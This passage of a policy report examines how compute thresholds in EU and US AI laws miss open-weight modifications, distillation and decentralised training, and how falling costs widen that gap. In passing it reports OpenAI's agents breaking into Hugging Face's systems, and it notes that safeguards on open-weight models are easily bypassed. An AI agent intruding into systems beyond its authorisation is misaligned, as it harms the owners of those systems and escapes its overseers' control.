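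Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that publishes its model's weights qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences fail this test, as do licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, such as Meta's Llama licences. The provider may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through its own paid website.

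The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must file the usual notice and incident reports even if it publishes the weights. However, many of the best-known open-weight models are below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates 4.2×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4×10^24 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7, 4.8×10^24 for a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba, 4.9×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 5.8×10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. None of the five would require a notice based on compute alone, though the Commission could still designate any of them as posing systemic risk. If their licences qualify, their developers also do not have to keep documentation for the AI Office.

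The EU has begun to use its powers over the providers it can reach, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that models released before August 2025, including the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels could provide information about models whose developers have no duty to report.

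### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. The European Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. It chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of small and large models unequally.

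When a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. As a result, the threshold for modifying a model that took 4.9×10^24 FLOP is about 1.6×10^24 FLOP if the modifier knows that figure, but 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 50 times lower, if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate it.

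A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and may avoid even that duty by publishing the result as open source. The main exception is that such a modifier must notify the Commission if the original model poses systemic risk, which is the only case where the rule reliably produces a report. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

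The one-third threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that when the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however large the change. Outsiders who modify a model in sequence could each stay below the threshold. If three teams each added 20 percent of the original compute, the total would be 60 percent, but on a plain reading none of them would become a provider.

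American state laws have no such fraction. California and New York count later modifications towards their threshold of 10^26 operations, as does Illinois, according to the bill text from its General Assembly. None of these definitions depends on whether the weights are public. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028.

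Read literally, this wording could make anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model above 10^26 operations a frontier developer, however little compute they add. A court might count only the modifier's own compute. The question hardly matters for the five models above, which each used at most one-seventeenth of the threshold. To bring gpt-oss-120B up to 10^26, a modifier would have to add about 19 times the compute OpenAI used to train it.

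### A fourteen-dollar modification

Modifying a model takes much less compute than training a new one because the original developer has already done most of the training. A new model needs trillions of tokens to learn language, facts and general skills, but changing an existing model's behaviour or improving one skill may take only a few million. Modifiers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which requires less memory and fewer chips.

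In January 2025 a team led by researchers at Stanford University published s1, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that they had trained to reason through problems step by step. They used 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 operations at 40 percent utilisation. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 27 to 50 percent. The original model has about 32.5 billion parameters and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.5×10^24 operations, or 350,000 times as many.

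DeepSeek's R1 is a much larger modification. DeepSeek built it by training its earlier model V3 to reason. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train and that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0×10^24 in total, so the further training took about 7×10^23. The table compares the two projects. It applies the one-third rule to R1 only for comparison, since the rule would not cover DeepSeek's changes to its own model. The costs assume each H100 rents for $2 an hour.

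| | s1, from Qwen2.5-32B | R1 (May 2025), from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Further training | 10^19 FLOP | 7×10^23 FLOP |
| Further training as a share of the original | 0.0003% | 21% |
| EU threshold for an outside modifier | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 1.1×10^24 FLOP |
| Rent for the original training | $4.9 million | $4.6 million |
| Rent for the further training | $14 | $1 million |

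Neither modification reaches the European threshold, and neither finished model's total training compute comes near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who could estimate V3's training compute could have done the work behind R1 without becoming a provider. Without that estimate, the lower threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP would have applied, and the work would have exceeded it by a factor of about 20.

Besides rent, the cost includes salaries, failed attempts and data preparation. The s1 team, for example, chose its 1,000 questions from about 59,000. The gains from a small run are also narrow. The s1 model improved mainly at mathematics and science questions, whereas the larger R1 run produced a broad improvement. On Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, V3 has 133 points and the May version of R1 has 142.

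### Many derivatives, few that matter

Alibaba said in September 2025 that others had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. That figure covers only one family of models and is over a year old, so the world total must be considerably higher. But a count of derivatives greatly overstates the number of developers worth monitoring. Hugging Face groups derivatives into fine-tuned models, small add-ons, merged models and compressed copies. A compressed copy is usually the same model in a form that runs on cheaper hardware.

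All this work takes little compute. If each of the 170,000 derivatives had taken 100 times as much compute as s1, together they would have used 1.7×10^26 FLOP. Even if all of that work had been done in the same 100 days, it would have required about 49,000 H100-equivalents. Twenty outside teams with runs as large as R1's in that period would add about 4,000. The total would be about 0.3 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

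The derivatives that matter make a strong model stronger or remove its safeguards. In a recent example, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, improved its own model, GLM-5.2, and released the result as GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company said that both versions used the same base model and that every gain came from further training, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In October GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for cyberattack and defence, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.2's licence allows outsiders to attempt similar training, but they would have to supply their own data and methods.

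How capable a model built on open weights could become depends partly on how close the original model is to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that open models are four months behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap would be six months under a stricter test, which requires the open model to have a higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11.

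Government testers have found similar gaps. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. But Epoch AI's measure of the general capability gap rose from three months to four, so there is no clear evidence that the overall gap is closing.

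These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies that build closed models also do not always release their best ones, and none of the comparisons includes the closed models released in November.

The 9-point rise from V3 to R1 is about as large as the gap between open and closed models. An unseen derivative that improved on the best open-weight model by a similar amount could therefore match the best public closed models. Assuming a gain that large is pessimistic, because much of R1's gain came from adding step-by-step reasoning, which today's leading open models already have. A monitoring body should at least assume that the best unseen derivative matches the best published open-weight model, since anyone can build on that model.

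### Distillation and the meaning of a compute figure

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for and that most laws don't count toward the student model's total. In the strict form that Epoch AI describes, the student learns from the scores that the teacher model gives to each possible next word. A competitor with only customer access to the teacher usually gets just the finished text, but it can still train on that text, as the s1 team did.

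Frontier laboratories regularly distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Meta, for example, trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models using a larger one, Behemoth. The international dispute is over companies distilling competitors' models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing products.

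Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told the agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not settle whether the companies had permission to use American models in this way. The American claim is harder to assess, because the companies would probably have made some progress without distillation.

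In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 points with an estimated 5.8×10^24 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150 with a speculative estimate of 6.6×10^25 FLOP for its training compute, about 11 times as much. At the rates Barnett cites, better methods alone would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 7 over that period. Distillation could explain some of the remaining difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

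If distillation does explain much of the difference, an accurate report from the student's developer could mislead a monitoring body, because it would show a small amount of compute for a model whose ability depends largely on a teacher trained by another company. The student could also improve whenever a better teacher became available, without its developer using more training compute.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause that addressed this problem. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause before it took effect. Even the original clause would have missed cheap projects like s1.

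The teacher's owner may have better evidence than any report from the student's developer. A company that sells access to its model can log who sends unusually large numbers of queries and what they ask for. American companies own most of the teachers at issue, so the United States, if it participated, could require them to report suspected large-scale distillation. This would not work for an open-weight teacher, because people can run it on their own machines.

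### Can outside tests replace reports?

The case for worrying less about open-weight developers is that anyone can test their models, and an independent test can be more trustworthy than a developer's description of its own product. CAISI and the AI Security Institute both assessed GLM-5.2 without needing a report from its Chinese developer. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. It also concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models.

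Defenders of openness add that published models help people protect computer systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that methods which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

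Tests are a limited substitute for reports because they cannot reliably establish how much compute a developer used, what it trained on or which unreleased models it has. They are also usually run after a model is published, when it is too late to withdraw it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that so far it does not cover open-source models.

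The consequences of a release can also be hard to foresee. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six browser versions. A closed-model developer that discovered this could tighten its safeguards or block the customers responsible. But an open-weight model's safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

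Outside testing can replace much of what original developers would report about a model's abilities, provided that governments test each leading model promptly. It reveals much less about what modifiers do. CAISI can download GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, but a criminal group that retrains the model on its own servers has no reason to release its version for anyone to test.

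## Training spread across many small sites

Large training runs have been fairly easy to locate because they needed thousands of chips in one place. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that let distant sites train one model together over ordinary internet connections. A company that trains this way can still file a report, but a volunteer network may have nobody to file one, and its machines may not appear on any list of large data centres.

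### Why developers keep their chips together

Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among thousands. In one common method, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At every step, each group calculates an adjustment to the weights. The groups then average these adjustments and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical.

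That exchange moves roughly as much data as the model contains, and a large run can repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. Data centres have special cabling for this, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts its speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens between servers. A typical home connection uploads less than 0.01 gigabytes a second. At that speed, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). V3 needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years.

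Breakdowns are another reason to keep chips together. When all copies of the model update in step, one failed chip can stop the run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An operator with its own data centre can replace a failed chip and resume from a saved checkpoint. It has no such control over strangers' machines, whose owners can disconnect them at any time.

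### One round of DiLoCo

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets each site train alone for a long stretch between exchanges. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the method formally. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
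2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends out the difference.
4. The sites, or a central server, average the differences.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the starting weights.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated weights and begins the next round.

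With M sites, the calculation for each weight in the fourth step is:

average difference = (1/M) × Σ (starting weight − weight at site m after training)

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The average change is a decrease of 0.04, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.46. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so it might set the weight to 0.45. The DeepMind researchers found that using this optimiser produced a much better model than simple averaging.

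They could let sites train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would only cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to ten, so long-distance runs also compress the data they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to 2 bits each. Including another 12 bits to mark each number's position, participants sent 1/146 of the original data. They stored what they had left out and added it to later rounds, so most of the information still arrived, but later.

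Training across many sites is somewhat less efficient because chips stand idle while the sites exchange data, although the delay has shrunk. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, the sites trained for 38 minutes and then spent more than eight minutes synchronising, so the chips were working 82 percent of the time. Covenant-72B is about seven times larger, but its participants needed only 70 seconds to synchronise after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were working 94.5 percent of the time.

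Model quality also falls as the number of sites grows, because each site's copy of the model drifts in a different direction. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same loss recurred with every eightfold increase, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute to match an ordinary run, though this extrapolates far beyond the eight sites measured.

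DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out small machines. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and eight rent for about $50 an hour. Pluralis, a start-up, avoids this by giving each machine only a few layers of the model, so people can join with a single consumer graphics card. The machines must communicate constantly, because they pass their results along a chain. Avraham and colleagues report that their system achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre.

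### One company or many strangers

The same methods serve two kinds of developer that a monitoring system should treat differently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which a central body coordinates, from decentralised training, which has no central coordinator. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake an ordinary company with several data centres for a network beyond the reach of the law.

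Large companies already train models across multiple sites, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, though neither has published the distances between them. One reason is reliability. Google DeepMind simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. When all the chips had to stay synchronized, the system did useful work only 40 percent of the time. Dividing them into 16 loosely connected groups raised this to 86 percent. In real but much smaller training runs, the method produced models about as good as those from standard training.

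Another reason to spread training across sites is to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a ten-gigawatt run spread over 23 American sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because using several sites requires more permits and more complicated engineering.

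Spreading a run in this way would hide very little. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example uses 300 megawatts, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run on its own in one to two weeks. The company's legal duty would also stay the same, because the European and Californian thresholds apply to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Distributed training by a known company therefore doesn't enlarge the blind spot beyond the foreign companies and state projects already counted.

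A decentralised network could be harder to hold to account. In a full peer-to-peer design, participants would check one another's work and merge their copies of the model without a central server, so no single person could report on the run or stop it. But Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no network was fully peer-to-peer. Most still relied on one server to merge the copies or one organisation to assign the work.

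The largest runs of 2026 had central points too. In Covenant-72B, a validator program scored participants' contributions and chose which to use. Participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large American company. Pluralis ran a gatekeeper program that admitted each machine. A government with questions about either run could start by asking Covenant AI or Pluralis, which both published reports under their staff's names.

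An authority would learn less about the participants. Covenant AI counted at least 70 from identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, but these identifiers can change hands, so even the organiser doesn't know the exact number. In Pluralis's design, no participant ever holds all the weights, so an authority could not download and test the model, as it can with an open-weight model, unless the organiser or the network gave it access.

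### Five runs, under 10^24 FLOP in total

The table lists the main models that developers have trained from scratch over the internet. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters and training data | Who supplied the chips | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants, up to 14 sites | 6×10^22 FLOP |
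| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 2.9×10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with the hardware; at least 70, up to 20 at a time | 4.8×10^23 FLOP |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 100 billion, 1.1 billion tokens | Macrocosmos, which rented 48 chips | 7×10^20 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | Anyone; 330 machines | 2.6×10^22 FLOP |

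Covenant-72B used the most compute, and no larger completed run has become known since. It used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which a developer would have to notify the European Commission. At its peak, the network had about 160 B200 chips, or roughly 400 H100-equivalents. That is 0.0025 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and less than each of the 300 small firms has in the earlier example.

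Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest run of its kind over the open internet. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, when it had used about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. The run tested whether the system worked, and its speed was about 65 percent of a comparable data centre's. Orion-100B counts as distributed training under Kryś and colleagues' proposed definition because Macrocosmos provided all the chips, from five American data centres. The company plans to let outsiders join later.

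These models have improved considerably. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, Consilience scored 24 percent, INTELLECT-1 scored 33 and Covenant-72B scored 67. Covenant-72B's score is slightly above the 66 percent of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is rather dated now. By the capability measure, the best known decentralised model is at least two years behind, compared with about four months for the best open-weight models.

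Decentralised networks may be more useful for improving an existing model than for training a new one. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, on reasoning generated by more than 800 machines. The benefit is unclear, because Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They could not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

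Even so, a volunteer network similar in size to the one that trained Covenant-72B could attempt an improvement on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, starting from a much better model than it could train itself. The further training that produced R1 took about 7×10^23 FLOP, only one and a half times as much as training Covenant-72B. The estimate of the blind spot should count such work with the other modifications of open-weight models.

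### A gap of a thousand or more

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. It also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up by about mid-2031.

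Recent growth looks slower than that. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute used in the largest completed runs rose eightfold in about 16 months. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier, so the gap would not be closing. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the nine months without a larger run also suggest slower growth. If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, as David Sacks says, they use about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

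Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It estimates 9×10^17 operations a second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. But Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that each participant processed about 12 million tokens in a 20-minute session. At that rate, twenty participants would perform about 8.5×10^16 operations a second, which is closer to 1/3,500 of the data centre's speed.

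Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main limit, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to reduce communication. Finding enough chips looks harder. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers and peaked at 2.4×10^18 operations a second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would give 2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training used. Kryś and colleagues warn against this direct conversion, because training a model is very different work from simulating proteins.

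Paid networks can grow larger than volunteer ones. Epoch AI values the machines that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. These machines can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much hardware a reward scheme can attract. From the volunteer and paid precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

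Training runs spread across many small sites could pass a legal threshold without reaching the frontier. A run using 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B would exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and one using about 210 times as much would exceed California's 10^26. If compute for these runs grew fivefold a year from March 2026, they would pass the two thresholds in early 2028 and mid-2029. At Epoch AI's 20-fold rate, they would pass them in spring 2027 and around the end of 2027.

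Start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, but they have missed ambitious targets. Prime Intellect aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Can compute thresholds survive?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds would fail. Ball already thought they became outdated quickly, because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute. Spreading a training run over several data centres would weaken them further. American proposals at the time would have made data centres identify only customers who used a large amount of compute, and a developer running a modest job at each site might never reach that amount. Ball also thought decentralized training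 was likely to progress, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from better methods.

Ball's example concerns rules for data centres and their customers. The thresholds in current AI laws apply to the developer, who would still have to report the whole run. But a developer willing to break the law would be harder to catch if no data centre operator saw enough of the run to question it. This matters because compute rules so far have relied on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out.

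In 2024, Ball acknowledged that it was unclear whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chip, and thought a network like Folding@home unlikely. Training Covenant-72B has since shown that a run can span many owners, and training Pluralis-8B has shown that it can mix hardware, but both runs were far below any legal threshold.

Alexander Long of Pluralis wants AI training that no company controls. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he aims for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the few companies that dominate AI. Pluralis builds networks for this kind of training, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, including less concentration of power and the chance to train on private data that never leaves its owner.

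Long further argues that networks could assemble more computing power than any company. Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use. But OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and Bitcoin's 2022 average was only about nine times that. Comparing electricity use also favors Bitcoin, because AI chips cost far more per watt than Bitcoin machines. Epoch AI compares the cost of the equipment instead, so it equates the whole Bitcoin network with a single large AI site.

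Others expect frontier training to remain visible. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told the news site Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. According to Transformer's article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud firms know which customers rent a great deal of compute. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, also told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology in its December 2025 review. It doubts that decentralised training networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, but expects them not to trail very far behind, because chips and training methods keep improving. The main caveat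 in Transformer's article is that reinforcement learning needs less communication and could make dispersed training more attractive.

Part of this disagreement is about which runs matter. Heim and Pilz describe the frontier, where few organisations have enough chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and far more than a dozen organisations own that many. Epoch AI accepts that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, decentralised projects limit the size of model that rules can reach. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that small sites working together could exceed the thresholds in current laws, at a cost that rises steeply towards the frontier.

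Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where developers can use their chips but not how many they need, so export controls still restrict what a country or company can train. They add that large companies can adopt any method that works for volunteers, which should help them keep their lead. But they worry that if a fully decentralised network produces a dangerous model, there may be no obvious way to shut it down.

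Existing evidence doesn't show how well these methods would work with hundreds or thousands of full copies of a model, since Covenant-72B combined at most 20 at a time. Nor has anyone tested whether payments can attract enough expensive AI chips, or whether a large network can keep going without a company at its centre. A run planned on the network that produced Covenant-72B could help answer all three questions. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan as a bet that the network's system of rewards matters more than the people who built it. If that proved right, a regulator might find no organiser to question and would have to look for the participants by other means, such as chip registers and informants.

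## How the unreported part changes as costs fall

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, and these two changes have opposite effects on reporting. Cheaper chips let more developers afford runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so more of them cross the compute thresholds and have to report. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so more developers can reach it with runs too small to report.

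### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI tracks chip costs by adding up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and dividing it by what the buyers paid. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 percent more computing power each year after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. The gain was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then computing power per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

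Developers outside the reporting system may not match this average. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export controls. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s, and this hardly improved between early 2024 and late 2025. Chinese companies can avoid this disadvantage by renting better chips abroad.

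At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, renting enough H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If rents fell as fast as performance per dollar has risen, the same run would cost about $42 million in three years, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $4 million. Each run would still use the same number of operations, so developers who could now afford one would still have to report it wherever a duty applied.

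### Threefold, sixfold or more

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. An older estimate is that this compute falls threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, traces this figure to a 2024 paper by Ho and others on models from 2012 to 2023. That paper focused on pre-training and measured how well models predict text. Its formula treated a year of better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data.

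Two other estimates are close to the older one, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices customers pay to run models and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware costs, the remaining drop was about threefold a year.

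The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise. The function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They then related capability to training compute, F:

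C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

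This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold rate, Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold rate, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The threefold and sixfold figures differ partly because they measure different things. Benchmark scores reflect some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which a measure of text prediction taken before post-training leaves out. The sixfold figure also covers more recent models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so even their estimate omits a method that many followers use.

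Using models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI tracked the least compute that any developer had needed to reach each level of capability and found that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This approach suits the study of unreported developers, because they will often be copying what others have already achieved. But it depends on a few models at each level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates can produce absurd rates, including one of 30,000-fold a year, and that developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold.

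### A $100 million model after three years

The two rates multiply, because a developer needs fewer operations and pays less for each one:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (hardware rate × efficiency rate)^t

With a hardware rate of 1.49, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year if methods improve threefold a year, and about 8.9-fold if they improve sixfold. The table applies the formula to a model that costs $100 million to train today.

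| Yearly improvement in methods | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $22 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | $11 million | $1.3 million | $140,000 | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | $6.7 million | $450,000 | $30,000 | 1 year |

Most of the fall in cost comes from better methods. If only chips got cheaper, the model would still cost $30 million after three years. These figures cover only the final training run.

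Two older cases fit the slowest row best. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Both cases predate reasoning models and the latest chips, so the sixfold row is a reasonable central case for planning, but threefold is a real possibility.

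The projection changes the three measures of the unreported part by very different amounts. In the earlier example of one large state project and 300 small firms, only the state project could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days, because a firm with 500 chips could manage about 1.7×10^24 FLOP in that time. If methods improved sixfold a year, every firm could train an equally capable model after about 2.3 years without buying more chips. If they improved threefold a year, it would take 3.7 years. The number of unreported developers with that capability would rise from one to 301, while the firms' share of world compute stayed below 1 percent.

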